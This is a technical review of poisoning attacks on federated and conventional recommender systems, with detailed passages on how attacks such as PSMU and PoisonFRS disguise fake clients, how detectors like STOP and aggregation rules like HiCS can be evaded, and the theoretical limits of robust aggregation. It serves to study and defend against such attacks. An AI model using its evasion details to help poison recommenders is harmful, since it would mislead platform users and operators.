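*Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced PSMU, an attack that needs no data on item popularity or users' public interactions. Each malicious client simulates a user with random preferences, works out what the model would recommend to that user, and tries to make the model rank the target item above those recommendations and above similar products.

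Invented users can stand in for real ones if the recommender suggests mostly the same popular items to everyone. Of the ten most recommended items, real and invented users shared nine on MovieLens-1M and all ten on Amazon music. With 0.1% of clients malicious (six on MovieLens and 16 on Amazon), the target item reached every user's top five within three epochs. The Amazon result probably overstates the danger to a good recommender, because the model attacked there placed a held-out item in the top 20 for fewer than about 2% of users.

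PSMU protects the recommender's accuracy by having its malicious clients send zeros for every item except the target, but this makes their updates conspicuous. An honest client sends non-zero updates for dozens or hundreds of items, so counting the non-zero items in each update should expose the malicious clients. Yuan and colleagues judged stealth by accuracy alone and didn't test this defense.

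*Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PoisonFRS, an attack in which the fake users have no data. The attacker guesses from the item vectors which items are popular, scales up the average of their vectors, and has every fake user pull the target item towards the result in each round. To disguise themselves, the fake users also change filler items, pulling them back to their values from before the attack. One fake user changed 83 different items over the whole attack, compared with an average of 76 for honest users. The number of filler items barely affected the hit ratio, so the disguise hardly weakened the attack.

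Fake users who take part in the same round send identical updates for the target, which a server could search for. Yin and colleagues therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value, and the hit ratio on Yelp stayed above 70%. They didn't test whether the noise was easy to detect, but it probably would be. With their learning rate of 0.05, an honest client comparing one pair of items could change a value by 1 only if the corresponding number in its user's vector were at least 20.

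The other evidence of stealth is a t-SNE plot in which honest and fake updates to the target are mixed together. Each malicious update equals the target's remaining distance from a fixed point, so it is largest when the attack starts and shrinks as the target approaches that point. A plot from a later round could therefore show much more mixing than one from the first.

Yin and colleagues also tested PSMU and found that it had no effect on Yelp, even with 10% fake users. They attribute this to sparse data, but the Amazon music data on which PSMU succeeded were sparser, containing 0.09% of possible interactions compared with 0.15% for Yelp. Differences between the recommenders are a more plausible explanation.

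### How few clients guard one row

PoisonFRS worked with 0.03% fake users, but this percentage understates the attacker's influence on the target's row. An unpopular item has almost no honest users who chose it. Most of its honest updates come from clients that happened to draw it as a random item. If each client draws one random item per interaction, an average item gets as many draws as there are interactions per item:

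| Dataset | Fake users at 0.03% | Honest clients expected to draw the target | HR@5, plain averaging | Lowest HR@5 with any of five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1 | 22 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yelp | 4 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| MovieLens-10M | 21 | 937 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| MovieLens-20M | 42 | 748 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The defences were the median, trimmed mean, Krum, norm clipping and HiCS, a method from Yuan and colleagues. They made a real difference only on MovieLens-10M, where there were the fewest fake users relative to honest clients, about 2%. Even there, the protection disappeared when the attacker had 35 fake users instead of 21.

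At an attack size of 0.5% on Yelp, about 73 fake users would outnumber the 22 honest clients and could set the median of that row to whatever they choose, although they are a tiny minority of all clients. A robust rule's limit on malicious clients therefore has to hold for each item separately, and it can be exceeded for an obscure item long before it is exceeded for the whole system.

Ordinary fake profiles did much worse than PoisonFRS in the same tests. With 0.5% fake users, none of the five older attacks that work through fake interactions raised the hit ratio above 6% on any dataset. With 10% fake users on Yelp, a bandwagon attack reached 62% of users, compared with 81% for PoisonFRS.

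### Defences built for recommenders

Yuan and colleagues adapted Krum to this setting by applying it to each item separately, using the gradient closest to the average of the others. They tested this and other defences against PSMU with two recommenders and two datasets. Accuracy fell in all four combinations with per-item Krum and with the median. Trimmed mean worked on MovieLens but not on Amazon, and norm clipping worked with only one of the recommenders.

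Their own defence, HiCS, limits the change to each item instead of looking for malicious clients:

1. The server clips each client's gradients to a maximum length.
2. It adds them to a running total for each item and releases only the largest totals in each round.
3. It clips every released total to the average length of those released.

If the released totals have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 14, the average is 5, so the server shortens the last one to 5. Adding more malicious clients then has little effect. PSMU reached every user with 1% malicious clients when the server used norm clipping alone, but reached no users even with 10% when the server used HiCS, with little loss of accuracy.

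PoisonFRS, however, still achieved a hit ratio of at least 70% against HiCS in 15 of Yin and colleagues' 16 tests. This may be partly because PoisonFRS had 250 rounds, while Yuan and colleagues' attacks ran for little more than a dozen epochs. HiCS limits how far an item moves in one round but not over many, so a constant push can still add up, as it did with PoisonedFL.

More recent comparisons don't settle which attack is strongest. *Spattack* (2025) promotes items to one group of users while disturbing the others as little as possible. In its tests, PoisonFRS failed to promote the target and PSMU severely reduced accuracy, which contradicts the original results for both. Median aggregation weakened Spattack but also made recommendations noticeably worse. The paper suggests averaging the median with a few nearby updates, much like one version of the trimmed mean. This might preserve accuracy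 but wouldn't help on a row where most updates are malicious.

Attackers who want to make recommendations worse in general can also use a recommender's own training method. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this through hard sampling, or training on the most difficult examples. According to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025), the UA-FedRec attack has clients misreport their number of interactions so that their updates count for more. The survey also describes GuardCQ, a defence that looks for malicious interactions by measuring what they contribute to the model.

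The server could also flag items whose vectors move unusually far, which these defences don't do. It holds every item vector, so it could run a check like Shams and Leith's without seeing any profiles.

The server could also compare the rows within one update. With the loss shown above and no added noise, every row an honest client sends is a multiple of the same user vector. PoisonFRS pulls the target and each filler towards separate points, so its rows would generally point in different directions. Privacy noise or a neural recommender would make honest rows less closely parallel. An attacker who knew about the check could also evade it by making the filler changes parallel to the target's, without weakening the push on the target.

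## How much effect an attack loses by staying hidden

Some disguises cost an attacker almost nothing, as parallel filler changes probably would, while others remove most of the attack's effect. To find out which, researchers need four results at the same attack size: the attack with and without its detectability constraint, each with the detector off and on. In the earlier example of 100 clients, ten malicious clients tried to lower an average of 1.0, and they moved it by these amounts:

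| | Check off | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained attack, each sends −99 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Constrained attack, each sends 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Staying hidden reduces the attack's effect by 9.9 (the difference within the first column), or 99%. In the second column, it gives the attacker a shift of 0.1 instead of none.

The check caught none of the constrained attackers, but it reduced the harm from 10.0 to 0.1 because they had to hide from it. A detector can therefore be very useful even if it catches nobody. To judge its value, an operator should compare the harm from the strongest attack with the detector off and with it on, whether or not the strongest attack in each case is constrained to avoid detection.

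A fair comparison between the hidden and undisguised versions of an attack requires the same attack size, victim model, data and measure of success, and equally thorough optimisation. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 attacks on recommenders and shows how much the original tests differed. Some used star ratings and others clicks, and Li and colleagues measured prediction error where most later researchers measured hit ratios. Cheng and colleagues built a software library, ShillingREC, to run common attacks on the same recommenders. This makes it easier to compare one attack with another, but researchers still have to build the undisguised version of each.

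### Which results researchers report

The table shows which of the four effects each study measured. "Detection only" means the researchers recorded how many contributions the detector caught, or whether the contributions passed a test, but did not measure the effect of those that remained.

| Study | Undisguised, detector off | Disguised, detector off | Undisguised, detector on | Disguised, detector on |
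|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, noisy and shifted ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, ratings drawn from a prior | Yes | Yes | Detection only | Detection only |
| Christakopoulou and Banerjee, GAN profiles | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fang, Gong and Liu, retest of Li and colleagues' attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, fillers chosen with a copy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
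| Lin and colleagues, Leg-UP | Yes | Yes | Detection only | Detection only |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, alternating minimisation | Yes | Yes | Detection only | Detection only |
| Lyu and colleagues, Cerberus | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mouri and colleagues, test of Min-Max | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, the pill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the ten measured all four. The others most often didn't measure the same attack without its disguise, or the effect that remained after the detector removed what it caught.

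The measured loss of effect varies widely, even for a single attack. Leg-UP's discriminator reduced the hit ratio by 7% to 83%, depending on the recommender, and the loss in Bhagoji and colleagues' attack shrank sharply within one more round. In the retest of Li and colleagues' attacks, the disguised version often did slightly better than the undisguised one.

If an attack has more effect when disguised, the undisguised version wasn't optimal, because an attacker with no constraint could also have chosen the disguised profiles. The same applies to the three of Guo and colleagues' four attacks that the pill made stronger under plain averaging.

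The fourth attack, reversed updates, gives more believable results. Under plain averaging, disguising the attack reduced the added error by a third. Multi-Krum protected the model from the undisguised attack, which had no noticeable effect, but the disguised attack raised the error rate to 76%.

### Why beating older attacks is weak evidence

Many papers on stealthy attacks compare a new attack with older ones while an existing detector is running. The new attack can win because it hides better or because it is stronger, and the comparison doesn't show which.

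In Huang and colleagues' tests, the new attack raised HR@10 by 0.0042 above its starting value with their detector running, compared with 0.0006 for PGA. But the new attack was also about twice as strong with the detector off, raising HR@10 by 0.0126 compared with 0.0065. It kept a third of its gain under detection. If PGA had also kept a third, it would have raised HR@10 by about 0.0022, so slightly more than half of the new attack's lead under detection came from stronger promotion. None of these figures measures what the new attack would have achieved if its designers had ignored detection.

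The detector matters as much as the older attacks. Lin and colleagues found that the FAP detector did badly against the AUSH attack. But *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning* (2026) reports that FAP caught every AUSH profile on MovieLens-1M at attack sizes of 0.35% and 1%, and 57% of them at 1.65% (with random targets).

The set-up may explain much of the disagreement, since the 2026 tests gave FAP ten starting accounts. An attack size of 0.35% is about 20 fake profiles on this dataset, so if all ten starting accounts were fake, half the fake profiles were known in advance. A finding that an attack evades FAP therefore applies to one way of running FAP, and an attacker can't count on a platform running it the same way.

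### A detector for highly concealed attacks

The same paper introduces STOP, a detector for attacks that use few accounts and imitate ordinary users. It works in four steps:

1. It describes each user by five numbers, such as how many items they have rated and how far their ratings depart from each item's history. It also links users who have rated at least ten of the same items.
2. It sets aside users whose rating habits are unusual, such as newcomers and people with niche tastes, because fake profiles tend to imitate typical users.
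3. It removes links that look accidental. It then separates stable links from those that change over the sequence of ratings, because a coordinated push on a target item is more likely to appear among the changing ones.
4. It places each remaining user at some distance from a common centre and flags anyone who is too far from it or too close.

If the inner and outer limits are $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, a user at distance $d$ gets the score

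$$s=(d-r_{\max})(d-r_{\min})$$

and STOP flags the user if $s$ is positive. With limits of 2 and 5, a user at distance 3 scores −2 and passes. Users at distances 1 and 7 score 4 and 10, and STOP flags both. The inner limit is meant for fake profiles that are too typical, much as Bhagoji and colleagues' distance check can reject an update for being too close to the others.

Attackers might be able to exploit the second step, because it could set aside a fake profile modelled on someone with unusual tastes before the last step examines it. However, such a profile would probably influence fewer people.

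The tests covered seven attacks on MovieLens-1M, FilmTrust and Douban, with attack sizes from 0.35% to 1.65%. The attacks were random profiles, bandwagon profiles, AUSH, Leg-UP, Tang and colleagues' optimised attack, CLeaR (designed for recommenders that use contrastive learning) and UBA (which allocates a limited attack budget). STOP caught 97.5% to 100% of the fakes in every setting but one, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest users. The exception was Tang and colleagues' attack on FilmTrust with unpopular targets, where only six accounts were fake and STOP caught 71% on average.

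Some older detectors also caught nearly all the fakes, but they wrongly flagged far more honest users, up to 12.5%. However, for Leg-UP with random targets, the detection rates of all five older detectors are identical to three decimal places on MovieLens-1M and FilmTrust, at all three attack sizes. That looks like a copying error, so STOP's lead over the older detectors is less certain than its own detection rates.

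STOP also misses some attacks that use very few fake users. On Douban with three fake users, it missed every fake from four attacks (random, bandwagon, CLeaR, and Tang and colleagues') but caught every fake from AUSH and Leg-UP. With six, it missed only Tang and colleagues' attack. The paper argues that such small attacks do little damage, because in the worst missed case with three fakes, the recommender's hit ratio for items people really chose fell only from 0.788 to 0.779. But that ratio measures the general quality of recommendations, which an attacker promoting one item doesn't need to lower. The test results don't include how many users saw the target item.

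STOP's settings also depended on known attacks. In its third step, a threshold is used to determine which links count as changing. On the test data, STOP caught about 83% of fakes when the threshold was 0.45 or below, and none when it was above 0.5. The published setting is 0.5, right at that cutoff. A platform without labelled fakes would have trouble finding the right value. Nobody has yet published a test of an attack built to evade STOP.

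### When most flagged accounts are honest

The honest share of flagged accounts, about 85% in the earlier example, can be even higher on a platform where fakes are rarer. Suppose a platform has a million honest users and 1,000 fake profiles, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 fakes and 10,000 honest users, so the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

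$$\frac{0.9\times 1{,}000}{0.9\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{900}{10{,}900}\approx 8\%$$

Different error rates give very different results on the same platform:

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accounts flagged | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,900 | 8% |
| 30% | 1% | 10,300 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,900 | 47% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 126,000 | 0.8% |

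In the second row, where the fakes are well disguised, the operator has almost as many accounts to review as before but finds only 300 fakes instead of 900. The last row uses the highest false-positive rate among the older detectors tested against STOP. That detector caught every fake in the experiment, but its list of flagged accounts would be useless here without further checks.

The published false-positive rate of the detector STOP is often 0.000. This is rounded to three decimals, so the actual rate could be as high as 0.05%, or about 500 genuine users in a million. STOP flagged only ten or eleven accounts in each of four datasets from Amazon, Dianping and JD, which had between 165,000 and 512,000 users each. The data was unlabelled, so nobody knows how many of the flagged accounts were fake or how many fakes STOP missed.

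A second detector can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Such a detector, with the same 90% and 1% rates, would flag about 810 fakes and 100 honest users among the 10,900 accounts already flagged, raising the share of fakes to 89%. If both detectors rely on similar statistics, they may flag the same unusual but honest users and miss the same well-disguised fakes.

When a list of flagged accounts contains many false alarms, the operator can also give those accounts less weight instead of deleting them. Losing 1% of honest profiles would probably hardly affect the recommender's accuracy, as Williams found, but deleting them would affect 10,000 people. This limits how strict a platform can be and makes it easier for attackers to hide.

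### Federated attacks under realistic conditions

For federated learning, a fair comparison also needs attack sizes that an attacker could plausibly reach. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested old and improved attacks at the small sizes they considered realistic. They built the improved attacks to get past the server's rule. In one, the client trains the model to do worse on ordinary data, then adjusts the update's length so that the server will accept it. In another, the client mislabels as much data as it can without making its update conspicuous.

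With plain averaging on the Purchase dataset of shopping records, poisoning the data of 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy only from 85.4% to 85.3%, while sending forged updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it to 76.4%. With a robust aggregation rule, even compromising 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Simple norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate rules.

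They also measured what the rules cost when nobody attacks. With 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data, accuracy on CIFAR10 was:

| Server's rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum lowers accuracy by about 40 percentage points here, while forged updates from 0.01% of clients lower it by less than four under plain averaging. Using Krum would therefore do more damage than the attack. These results are five years old, and later attacks such as PoisonedFL are harder to stop at larger attack sizes. Clipping is still worth using because it lowers accuracy only slightly.

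In 2026, Chen and colleagues revisited the question using backdoor attacks. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections in the "ideal" setting, while all three varied in the "practical" setting.

Random selection alone weakens an attacker considerably. With ten malicious clients among the 100, a round includes one on average, and about a third of rounds include none. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. Many earlier experiments assumed that a fixed number of malicious clients took part in every round.

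Several backdoors worked almost perfectly on many datasets under ideal conditions, but results depended much more on the data under practical conditions. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the edge-case backdoor still worked consistently, but the split trigger and model replacement did much worse. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR10 and on two text datasets. More malicious clients didn't always help, and success often varied widely between rounds. On Purchase, the split trigger worked well at one attack size, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that size, which would have exposed the attack.

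Chen and colleagues chose not to use a robust defence, so their results only show how attacks perform without a detector. They also left out untargeted attacks, so there are no accuracy losses to compare with those from 2021. Omitting a robust defence reflects practice, since only two of the nine industrial platforms they surveyed list a robust rule such as Krum. On the other seven, an attacker may face no check on updates. The main constraint there is keeping ordinary accuracy high, and Chen and colleagues found that boosting updates can lower it noticeably.

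### Harm that no aggregation rule can rule out

Better detectors can make a hidden attack lose more of its effect, but they can't always make it lose all of it. Suppose 100 clients each send one number, and the server has to estimate the average of the honest clients' numbers. Eighty clients send 0, ten send 1 and ten send −1. If the ten that sent −1 are malicious, the honest average is 10/90, or about 0.11. If the ten that sent 1 are malicious, it is about −0.11. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any estimate will be off by at least 0.11 in one of them.

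No detector can help here, because the malicious clients behave exactly as honest clients with different data would. The server needs outside information, such as a clean dataset or a few clients it knows to be honest. If the honest clients had all sent the same number, the ten malicious ones could have imitated them only by sending that number too.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a general limit. They measure how much honest clients differ by two constants, $G$ and $B$. If $\nabla_i$ is honest client $i$'s gradient and $\bar\nabla$ is the average over the honest clients, they require

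$$\text{average of }\lVert\nabla_i-\bar\nabla\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\bar\nabla\rVert^2$$

$G$ covers differences between clients' gradients that remain even when the model is fully trained. $B$ allows the gradients to differ more when the model is far from its optimum. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had proved a limit for the case $B=0$, but that case excludes even simple problems. If one client's gradient is $\theta$ and another's is always 0, the gap between them grows with $\theta$, so no fixed $G$ is large enough.

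With $m$ malicious clients among $n$, Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for the honest clients only if

$$\frac{m}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{n-(2+B^2)m}$$

Here $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The second fraction shows how the unavoidable error depends on the attack size:

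| Malicious clients | $B^2=0$ | $B^2=1$ | $B^2=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No guarantee |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3.0 | No guarantee |

When $B^2=3$, no algorithm can guarantee anything once a fifth of clients are malicious, even though most are honest. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the share Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for forged updates, the unavoidable error is less than a thousandth of what it is at 10%. This supports their objection to experiments with large attacks, because much of the harm in those experiments may have been impossible to prevent.

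Allouah and colleagues also show that a robust version of gradient descent can match this limit up to constant factors. But a rule can meet a formal definition of robustness and still do much worse. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a limit by choosing a rule that meets such a definition but gives the same result for two problems with different solutions. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a rule that meets such a definition but makes training minimise the wrong function. Both results describe the worst rule that a definition allows, so the median or trimmed mean may not do that badly.

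All these limits describe the worst case over possible data, so the actual harm on a given dataset may be smaller. They apply to the honest clients' average loss, so they are most relevant to untargeted attacks. A backdoor that changes the answer for a few rare inputs barely affects that average, so a model can have nearly the best possible loss and still contain a backdoor.
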